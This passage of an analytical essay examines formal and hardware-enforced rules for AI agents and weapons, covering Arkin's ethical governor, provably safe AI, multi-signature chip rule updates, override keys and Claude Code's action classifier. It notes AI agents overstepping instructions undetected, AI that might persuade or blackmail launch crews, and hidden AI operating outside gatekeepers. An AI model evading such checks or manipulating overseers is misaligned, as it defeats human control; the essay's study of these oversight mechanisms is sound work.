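A content check that requires the specification to hold in every possible outcome would also reject every strike of this kind, because it is always possible that Russia was not going to attack. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that people can be very confident in a warning but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty." The travel agent would have the same difficulty if it could not see how much money was left. To let any strike through, the designer would have to require only a minimum probability, such as 95 percent, and somebody would have to choose that threshold too.

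In practice the planner has to persuade a lawyer, and the officers in the chain of command then have to be satisfied with the order. A lawyer or an officer can ask where *p* came from, request a second estimate, or notice that the planner seems to want the strike. They may still be wrong, and two lawyers may disagree about the same evidence.

A device could not have that conversation. It would take *p* and *q* from whichever intelligence agency the government had designated, which would be the appointed expert. The check would then confirm that the right office had supplied the forecast and that the multiplication was correct, so whoever controlled the forecast would determine the result.

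### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers have tried to encode parts of the law of war. The best-known example is the ethical governor, a prototype that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built with US Army funding and described in 2009. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. As *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the hope was that a robot under such control could behave better than human soldiers, who sometimes commit violence under the stress of combat.

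The governor sits between the software that decides what the robot should do and the hardware that does it, so every lethal action has to pass through it. Its long-term memory holds rules from the laws of war, and changing them takes special permission from two people. Its short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor does the following:

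1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with the prohibitions. If the attack would break one, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
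4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would cause the least damage while still destroying the target. If even that would cause too much damage for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

The default is therefore not to fire. The robot may fire only when nothing prohibits it and there is a positive reason to do so, which is a stricter rule than allowing anything not forbidden.

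Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation, with an unmanned aircraft and made-up figures for its weapons. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a point where the aircraft can release a 500-pound bomb and spare both buildings, and it allows the attack, although anyone in the taxi might die.

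Those results show that a program can apply a few written rules to a described situation. They are much weaker evidence that a robot could apply the rules in a war, because the simulation supplied the description. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the work and argued that it would eventually be possible. The governor requires a minimum certainty that a target has been identified correctly, but that helps only if the robot estimates its own certainty accurately.

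*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* argues that someone or something has to classify a person as a fighter or a civilian before any coded rule can apply, and that this is extremely hard when fighters wear no uniforms. A governor with flawless rules would still allow the killing of a civilian misclassified as a fighter, and would log the attack as lawful. The paper concedes that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers than humans, but asks whether it would be better to use AI to abolish war.

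Proportionality is the least fully encoded requirement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that no known ethical governor could do the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's prototype had a step called proportionality, but it could not do this inference. The prototype gave each target a "military necessity" score from 1 to 5 and used a table to set the acceptable collateral damage for each score, from none for a score of 1 to a "high" amount for a score of 5.

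The governor could therefore help by finding the least destructive way to hit a target, but it could not work out how much the target mattered. The necessity score was another judgment that it had to accept because of who supplied it. If a commander gave every target a score of 5, the limit on collateral damage would almost disappear, although the prohibitions on hitting hospitals and landmarks would still apply.

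Later researchers tried to prove that such a component works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies formal verification to an "ethical consequence engine", which predicts the results of a robot's possible actions and helps it choose among them. Some of the same researchers had already done similar work on how a self-driving vehicle selects its plans. Such proofs can show that the robot picks the least bad option according to its predictions, but not that the predictions are right.

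Arkin's governor and the Airlock both check every action before allowing it. The governor must itself determine whether the rules permit an attack, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate on the spot. The Airlock can enforce more complicated rules because the agent supplies the proof that its action complies, but neither system makes it easier to identify a civilian.

### Lawful and wise

Even a machine that judged legality perfectly could allow a nuclear strike that was based on a misunderstanding, against the national interest, or not absolutely necessary. Knight-Boyle lists these three kinds of use separately from illegal use.

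People who disagree about whether a strike is proportionate still agree that civilian deaths count against it and military advantage counts in its favor, but they have no such agreement about what makes a strike wise. Suppose Russia destroys an allied air base with one small nuclear weapon, and two advisers accept the same facts and forecasts. One thinks failing to reply in kind would end the alliance, while the other thinks no alliance is worth the risk of a larger nuclear war. To encode "wise", the programmer would have to side with one of them in advance.

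More information would not necessarily settle whether an order is right. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the atomic bomb, prepared a memorandum that President Truman read. Its opening sentence, which Knight-Boyle quotes, presents the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives and money. A device that tested an order against those aims alone would have given no weight to the people of Hiroshima. More than eighty years later, people still disagree about whether dropping the bomb was right, even though they know how the war ended.

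A government could write part of its view of what is wise into a rule, such as a ban on using nuclear weapons first. A machine that checked orders against that rule would be enforcing a policy, which might be a bad one in a crisis that nobody had foreseen.

### Guarantees about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro, who advocate formal guarantees for AI, write that provably safe systems could counter every risk in a well-known survey of catastrophic AI risks, including bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. Several critics think this greatly overstates what proofs can do.

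Dickson's basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols, which can only approximate the world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right and the causes don't overlap, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

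Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

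Effects on society may be even harder to specify. A chatbot's answer could end up in a private email or a politician's speech, so proving that it will not mislead anyone would require a model of unknown readers. "Misinformation" is itself difficult to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of software-testing tools makes a similar complaint about the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, which relies on an explicit world model. The speaker argues that someone still has to show that the model matches the world well enough. The speaker says that proving synthesized DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and would rather have researchers work out specific threats directly.

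Omohundro replied to Dickson at length. In the discussion under the essay, he argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. They also don't need to simulate everything. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. Its total energy *E* never changes:

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

Here *v* is the weight's speed and *x* is its distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so ½*kx*² is at most *E*, and *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). Finding this limit doesn't require calculating where the weight will be at any given moment.

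Another commenter doubted that anyone would find such a neat shortcut for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behavior is hard to predict in detail, but replied that people can still constrain the system and prove that it stays within those constraints. This is a good answer if the constraint concerns something simple between the AI and the world, such as a valve or a payment system, but it is less helpful if the constraint is "do not harm anyone".

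Omohundro's other main example is bridges. Engineers have built millions of them and trust them because they have tested design rules. If someone wrote those rules in a language such as Lean, an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them. That proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the rules themselves are sound. Confidence in the rules comes from long experience with real bridges, including some that collapsed. There is no comparable experience with pathogens designed by AI. An attacker would also search for the weakest point in a design, which a river does not do to a bridge.

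Proponents' proposals are easier to defend when they promise narrower guarantees. Omohundro wants formal gatekeepers between an AI and the machines it controls to enforce coarse but precise safety criteria. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked an impossible version of the DNA proposal. The realistic version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, requires no simulation of the human body. Similarly, a proof that a chip will not leak its secret keys concerns a device that people designed and can describe exactly.

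Dickson would still object that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it could contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing fault. He thinks any guarantee about a physical machine would need intensive and continuous inspection. This objection applies to narrow guarantees as much as broad ones, but it is a reason to inspect the machines rather than to give up on the proofs.

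A narrow specification makes the world model easier to build but covers fewer harms. A synthesizer that checks orders against a list will miss dangerous sequences that are not on it. Checking each DNA fragment separately might not be enough either, since Dickson cites research in which scientists constructed an infectious horsepox virus from synthesized fragments. A broad rule such as "make nothing harmful" would cover both cases, but nobody knows how to check it. The same trade-off explains why a warhead's flight sensor works very well but prevents few harms.

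Which side is right therefore depends on the danger. If the worst outcomes all require something a narrow rule can identify, such as a known pathogen or a very large training run, proofs about well-understood hardware could prevent a lot of harm. Such proofs would do little against an AI that persuades people to do something terrible, or one that builds its own equipment outside any gatekeeper's control. Omohundro conceded that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem. His long-term answer would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, a far more ambitious goal than making a DNA synthesizer safe.

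The two sides are closer to agreeing on numerical estimates of risk than on proofs of safety. Another talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, compares advanced AI to medicines and argues that AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from a proof about the human body. Dickson says he would find the claims for formal methods much more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates.

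### Checking the specification itself

AI has made proofs much easier to produce since Dickson wrote. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports on "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Success rates were 82 percent in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Success at a related task, automatic verification, rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. AI has become much better at proofs since those 2025 figures.

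Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted whether it would help with models and specifications. Progress in vericoding does not resolve that doubt. A program can provably meet its specification and still be bad because the specification is bad. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study that traced failures in verified systems to the systems' specifications and their interactions with unverified components.

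In 2026 they proposed using AI to look for the mistakes. A "formalizer agent" would ask the parties what they want, draft the clauses, and explain them in plain language. It would then search for situations that satisfy every clause but nobody would want. In the travel example, it might show the family a trip whose flight and hotel are a week apart and ask whether that would be acceptable, a question they could answer without reading any formulas.

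This seems a promising way to find omitted harms, because people often recognize a bad outcome more easily than they can write a rule against it. But the search can only produce situations that the records can describe. If the contract has no field for dates, the formalizer can't show a trip with the wrong dates unless it first identifies dates as relevant. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested the idea, but they propose measuring how often contracts capture what people intended, using examples designed to show differences between the two.

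Checking a world model takes observation. The parties could compare the payments the Airlock recorded with the company's statements each month, which would reveal an unexpected fee after the first time it appeared. That is soon enough for a holiday, but a model of how Russia would respond to a nuclear strike has no past cases to be compared with, and the first would come only after a strike, when it is too late to correct the model.

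Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) that specifying correct behavior through software, data and rules faces fundamental barriers as well as practical ones. Young shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a less serious obstacle for proof-carrying systems than for a device, like Arkin's governor, that has to reach the answer alone. A correct "yes" to an NP-complete problem always has a short justification that a computer can check quickly, and proof-carrying systems leave the search for that justification to whoever wants to act.

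## Who may set, change or override the specification

The specification in a device's memory is data, so the device needs a way to tell a genuine new version from a forged one. It would normally check a signature. If *k*′ is the key for updates, and a message *u* arrives with a new specification *φ*′, the device follows this rule:

replace *φ* with *φ*′ if authority(*u*, *k*′) passes.

Any content check with a changeable specification therefore depends on an authority check on who may change it. Whoever holds *k*′ can get a forbidden action approved by installing a specification that allows it and then requesting it. Suppose the family's travel contract let the agency amend the terms by itself. The agency could add a stranger's address to the list of approved passport recipients, and its agent could then prove that sending the passport there complies. With every part of the system working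 correctly, the Airlock would send it.

A thief could do the same with a stolen key. In the car industry, a manufacturer's root key authorizes other keys, which sign the firmware for its vehicles. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security chips in cars, warns that someone who compromises this signing system could spread "malicious but validly signed firmware" on a large scale. An attacker who can't find a flaw in a rule-enforcing AI chip could likewise compromise the system that signs its firmware.

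The simplest arrangement is to give each specification one named owner, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) does in its method for companies that use AI agents. Engineers who discover that a rule relies on missing or outdated data report it, but only the owner may change the specification. This works well in a company, where managers can replace a bad owner, but it does little good when the owner is a government and the rule exists to restrain it.

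### Rules for changing rules

Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which are secure hardware that controls how people create and update other provable contracts. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local laws. At the highest level, a meta-contract might contain basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

The voting procedure is an authority check with several keyholders. The other two examples are content checks on the new specification, and some of these checks are practical. Suppose a meta-contract bars amendments that raise the family's budget above 2,000 euros. An amendment that sets the budget at 1,800 passes and one that sets it at 2,500 fails, whoever proposes them. But nobody knows how to write "basic human values" this precisely, and a requirement to obey local laws offers little protection against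 a government that can change the laws first.

A meta-contract is itself a specification, so someone may want to amend it too. Designers could add more levels, each with its own key, but eventually they must stop. If people can change the top rule, a group that controls enough votes can permit anything, but if nobody can change it, a mistake in it lasts as long as the hardware does.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use provable contracts to control, among other things, nuclear weapons. They worry that an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who carry out launch procedures, so they want hardware to enforce precise conditions for each action. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro similarly argues that people should define the rules in advance instead of approving each action, partly because people are slow and can be manipulated.

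This protects the launch crew from manipulation but makes the rule's authors a more valuable target. One corrupt author could weaken every device that uses the rule, whereas firing a missile takes more than one launch officer. But the authors have months to work instead of minutes, and other people can examine what they write. Omohundro suggests that organizations like NIST, the US standards agency, could write shared contracts for security and correctness. That seems reasonable for a rule against leaking secret keys, but a standards agency has no special competence to decide when a country may use nuclear weapons.

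Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before selling a drug. Society would still agree on the standards for AI, but hardware would enforce them automatically. This loses an advantage of experts, who can notice when a standard makes no sense for a particular product. Tegmark and Omohundro also recognize the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their regulators. They write that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

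### Updates that need several signatures

In the update process that Petrie and Aarne describe for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), the guarantee processor counts the valid signatures on an update and installs it if at least *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed. As with the missile crews, *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. Small changes could require fewer signatures than large ones. For example, a simple majority might be able to move a computing limit within a set range, while replacing the whole ruleset would take a supermajority.

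An update can also change who approves later updates. If any three of five governments could make such a change, they could remove the other two from the list of signers. That list therefore needs at least as much protection as the rules.

Aarne and Petrie would start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, all of whom must sign. They expect major states to insist on a veto because a majority could otherwise write rules against one of them, such as one that slows a type of chip used mainly in that country. The table compares this plan with some alternatives.

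| Who must agree to a change | Who could abuse this | If a rule proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver | Any approver, by refusing to sign until the others make concessions | One approver can keep it in force |
| *k* of *n* members | Any *k* members, by writing rules that hurt the rest | *k* members can correct it |
| The chip's owner, who may decline updates | The owner, by keeping an old version with a loophole | The owner will accept a looser rule but may refuse a stricter one |

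To stop owners from declining stricter rules, Aarne and Petrie would make each version of the rules expire after, say, three months. A chip without a newer version would then lock down. This also makes an approver's veto much more powerful, because withholding one signature could eventually shut down every chip. In the worst case they describe, a state secretly learns to bypass the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign, which disables everyone else's.

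Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current version. If one signature is enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a few of its own data centers. If an extension takes two of three approvers, any two could refuse to sign until the third gave them what they wanted. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so it cannot approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had implemented a detailed design for approval by several governments.

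Requiring every approver to sign also means the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but tends to make the rules looser and slower to change.

### Limits fixed at manufacture

David Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEGs also included permanent limits on future rules. Governments could update the ruleset, but no update could, for instance, force chips to report back to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues thought these limits were probably infeasible in early versions too, because engineers would need a formal language for rules, a definition of "backdoor" in that language, and a layer of permanent firmware that was correct from the start. They also saw little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would choose to limit their own power.

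Nobody can abuse a permanent limit by amending it later, but whoever writes the first version might include a rule that favors them or a loophole that only they know about. If the limit proves wrong, fixing it requires the cooperation of the chips' owners, and an owner who benefits from a loophole has no reason to help.

A baseline ruleset is a more modest permanent limit. A chip would revert to this ruleset whenever its current rules expired, and the ruleset would always allow some kinds of work, such as any computation on a small enough cluster. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could also permanently allow particular AI models that the authorities had approved as safe, but if one later turned out to be dangerous, the chips would keep running it.

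Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Aarne and Petrie consider this easier to build than most limits on future rules, since it could mean just letting owners decline updates. It might suit a world that had adopted very strict rules after an AI accident and wanted to relax them gradually, but the rules could not be tightened if a new danger were discovered.

Chip owners could also bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period. Two rival companies might each commit their chips to the same safety rule for a year, with no way to withdraw early, and each could verify the other's commitment. Nobody else would gain the power to impose rules on them, and a bad rule would last at most a year. But the scheme is voluntary, and a reckless developer would have little reason to join.

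All these limits apply only to the chips that contain them. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing new chips without the limits, although other states would have some time to react.

### A thousand wrongful refusals

Even a well-written specification can cause trouble if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose AI agents request 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 break the specification. The checker refuses all 10 but also wrongly refuses 0.1 percent of the compliant actions:

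999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 wrongful refusals.

Only about 1 percent of the refusals are correct, so a person who assumes every refusal is a mistake will be right about 99 percent of the time. For half the refusals to be correct, the checker could wrongly refuse no more than one in 100,000 compliant actions.

An error rate of 0.1 percent is plausible. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier reviews the riskier actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a test on 10,000 real actions, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million compliant actions would produce about 4,000 wrongful refusals. The classifier also missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A proof checker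 should not miss violations of its specification, but nobody has measured how often it would refuse a compliant action because the agent had found no proof.

Letting agents try again makes wrongful refusals much less of a nuisance. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way to do the task. It asks a person for help only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose agents found permitted alternatives after 95 percent of the wrongful refusals in the example, but none of the 10 rightful ones. People would then have to deal with only 60 refusals. One in six would be rightful, which would give people a much better reason to read each one carefully.

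### What an override key does

People who run into a thousand mistakes will want a way around the checker. The obvious one is an override that opens with a key. If *o* is the override message and *j* is its key, the device now works like this:

allow *a* if content(*a*, *s*, *φ*) passes or authority(*o*, *j*) passes.

A forbidden action fails the first test, so whether the device allows it depends entirely on the key. The device is then only a lock on the actions that the specification was supposed to prevent. If a president held the override key to a machine that blocked unlawful nuclear strikes, the machine could delay an unlawful strike ordered by the president but not prevent it.

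Giving the key to someone else adds a second person's judgment, but this helps only if that person examines the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people will. Users approve 97 percent of the individual actions that Claude Code asks them about. About 62 percent of users have used a mode that skips the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

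Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting the classifier, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Someone asked to overturn a refusal might also pay more attention than someone who sees a prompt for nearly every command. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, so they don't approve everything automatically.

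Anthropic's system has some "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secret data to outsiders. But the user can switch to another mode or run the command personally. That is sensible on a programmer's own computer, but if a chip that is supposed to restrain its owner let the owner bypass a ban in the same way, the ban would be voluntary.

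A designer could limit the override by adding a second, shorter specification that the key cannot bypass. For example, the family might waive the minimum hotel rating but not the rule about where the passport may go. This keeps a content check on the worst actions, but nobody can quickly correct a wrongful refusal under the second specification, so its rules must be few and very reliable.

### When refusing is the safe choice

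Deterrence depends on valid orders being carried out, so nuclear forces tolerate very little risk that one will fail. Planners can allow for the breakdown of individual missiles by assigning more than one weapon to an important target. A faulty content check would be harder to plan around, because if every warhead used the same specification and the same inputs, they might all reject the same valid order.

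Most AI actions can wait. In the example of a million actions, let *H* be the average harm from a forbidden action and *C* the average cost of a wrongful refusal. Refusing prevents 10 forbidden actions at the cost of about 1,000 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile if

10*H* > 1,000*C*, or *H* > 100*C*.

Refusal by default is easy to defend for a travel agent, because retrying a booking takes a few minutes while a stolen passport can cause months of trouble. It is also defensible for a laboratory machine that might synthesize a dangerous virus, since most legitimate orders can wait a day. Wrongly refusing a training run costs more because expensive chips sit idle, but the developer can usually start the run later.

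Some systems cannot safely stop. A hospital ventilator may need to change a patient's oxygen supply at once, and a power grid may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a much larger blackout. A defense system that does not fire at an incoming missile may let it hit a city. In any of these cases, a wrongful refusal could be about as harmful as a forbidden action, so *H* would be nowhere near 100 times *C*. The designer should choose a fallback that is safer than doing nothing, such as a simple backup controller or, if there is time, a trained person.

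Even systems that must sometimes act quickly have parts that can wait. A grid operator can refuse unproved changes to its control software while still allowing emergency disconnections. A nuclear first strike when no attack is under way can usually wait for a second opinion. Retaliation may not be able to, so the certification proposals make an exception for an enemy attack.

Rules enforced by chips can also stop work that has nothing to do with the danger. NVIDIA argues against remote shutdown controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, noting that its chips are in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, which would spare many of those devices. But a hospital might run a diagnostic model in an AI data center. If governments failed to agree on the next ruleset, the model would stop unless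 a baseline ruleset allowed it to run.

Hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it creates a similar risk. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could use this feature to disable equipment. An attacker who could not steal or misuse a chip might still trigger its defenses, and if the chip runs a ventilator or a weapon, disabling it could be harmful in itself.

### Power over everyone's chips

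The main political objection to rules in hardware is that they concentrate power in the hands of whoever writes them. Petrie and colleagues concede that these people could exert great power over the devices using very few resources. A government that passes an oppressive law usually needs police, judges and officials to enforce it, and some of them may refuse, whereas a chip enforces whatever rule it has.

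Ansari lists several ways this power could be misused. Officials might suppress academic or open-source research, authoritarian governments might use the controls against their own citizens, and large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors. For example, a rule that every large model must pass a very expensive audit could protect the public but also shield the few companies that can afford it from competition.

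States also distrust controls that another state might hold. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The accusation suggests that chips with a real backdoor would be hard to sell, though it is not evidence that the H20 has one.

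*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that persuading countries to adopt such hardware is a bigger obstacle than building it. It expects chipmakers to prefer one international standard to several national ones, and to gain access to more markets. These benefits might persuade chipmakers, but a government that fears losing its computers in a crisis needs a different assurance. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, though either might be able to shut the device down by changing its own processor's output.

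The most commonly proposed safeguard against abuse is to require several governments to approve each rule. This makes it hard for one state to use the rules against another, but it protects citizens less, because governments that disagree about almost everything else might all be willing to restrict AI models that help people evade censorship. A baseline ruleset would help by preventing any government from banning small models on every chip.

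Petrie and colleagues also point out that a ruleset normally applies to everyone, while an authority that issues licenses can shut down one company or person. This is a good reason to prefer general rules to licenses where both would work. But officials can write a general rule that affects only one company in practice.

Another reply to the objection is to use the chips only for verification, where they produce evidence without blocking anything. A developer who refused to provide the evidence would face ordinary legal or diplomatic consequences. Aarne and Petrie argue that this gives governments no new means of direct control. Verification alone answers the objection better than multiple signatures do, but it cannot stop a forbidden action before it happens.

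Whether verification would be enough depends partly on how tempting it is to cheat. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth *W*, while losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a probability *d* of catastrophe, and the first side to cheat wins a race without a catastrophe with probability *p*, cheating pays only if

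*W*(1 − *d*)*p* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the cheater needs a better than 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep the cheater's chance below that. But the result depends heavily on guesses about what governments want. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

Verification also has an advantage if one side finds a way to cheat. The other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the cheating, whereas chips that enforce a ruleset would keep restricting the side that had obeyed it.

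Aarne and Petrie finally argue that governments will adopt a system like this only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some oversight anyway. Hardware could make that oversight more private and give more countries a say in it. This is a fair point about a government that has already decided to act, but the fear that led to the controls might fade while the chips, and the power to write their rules, remained.
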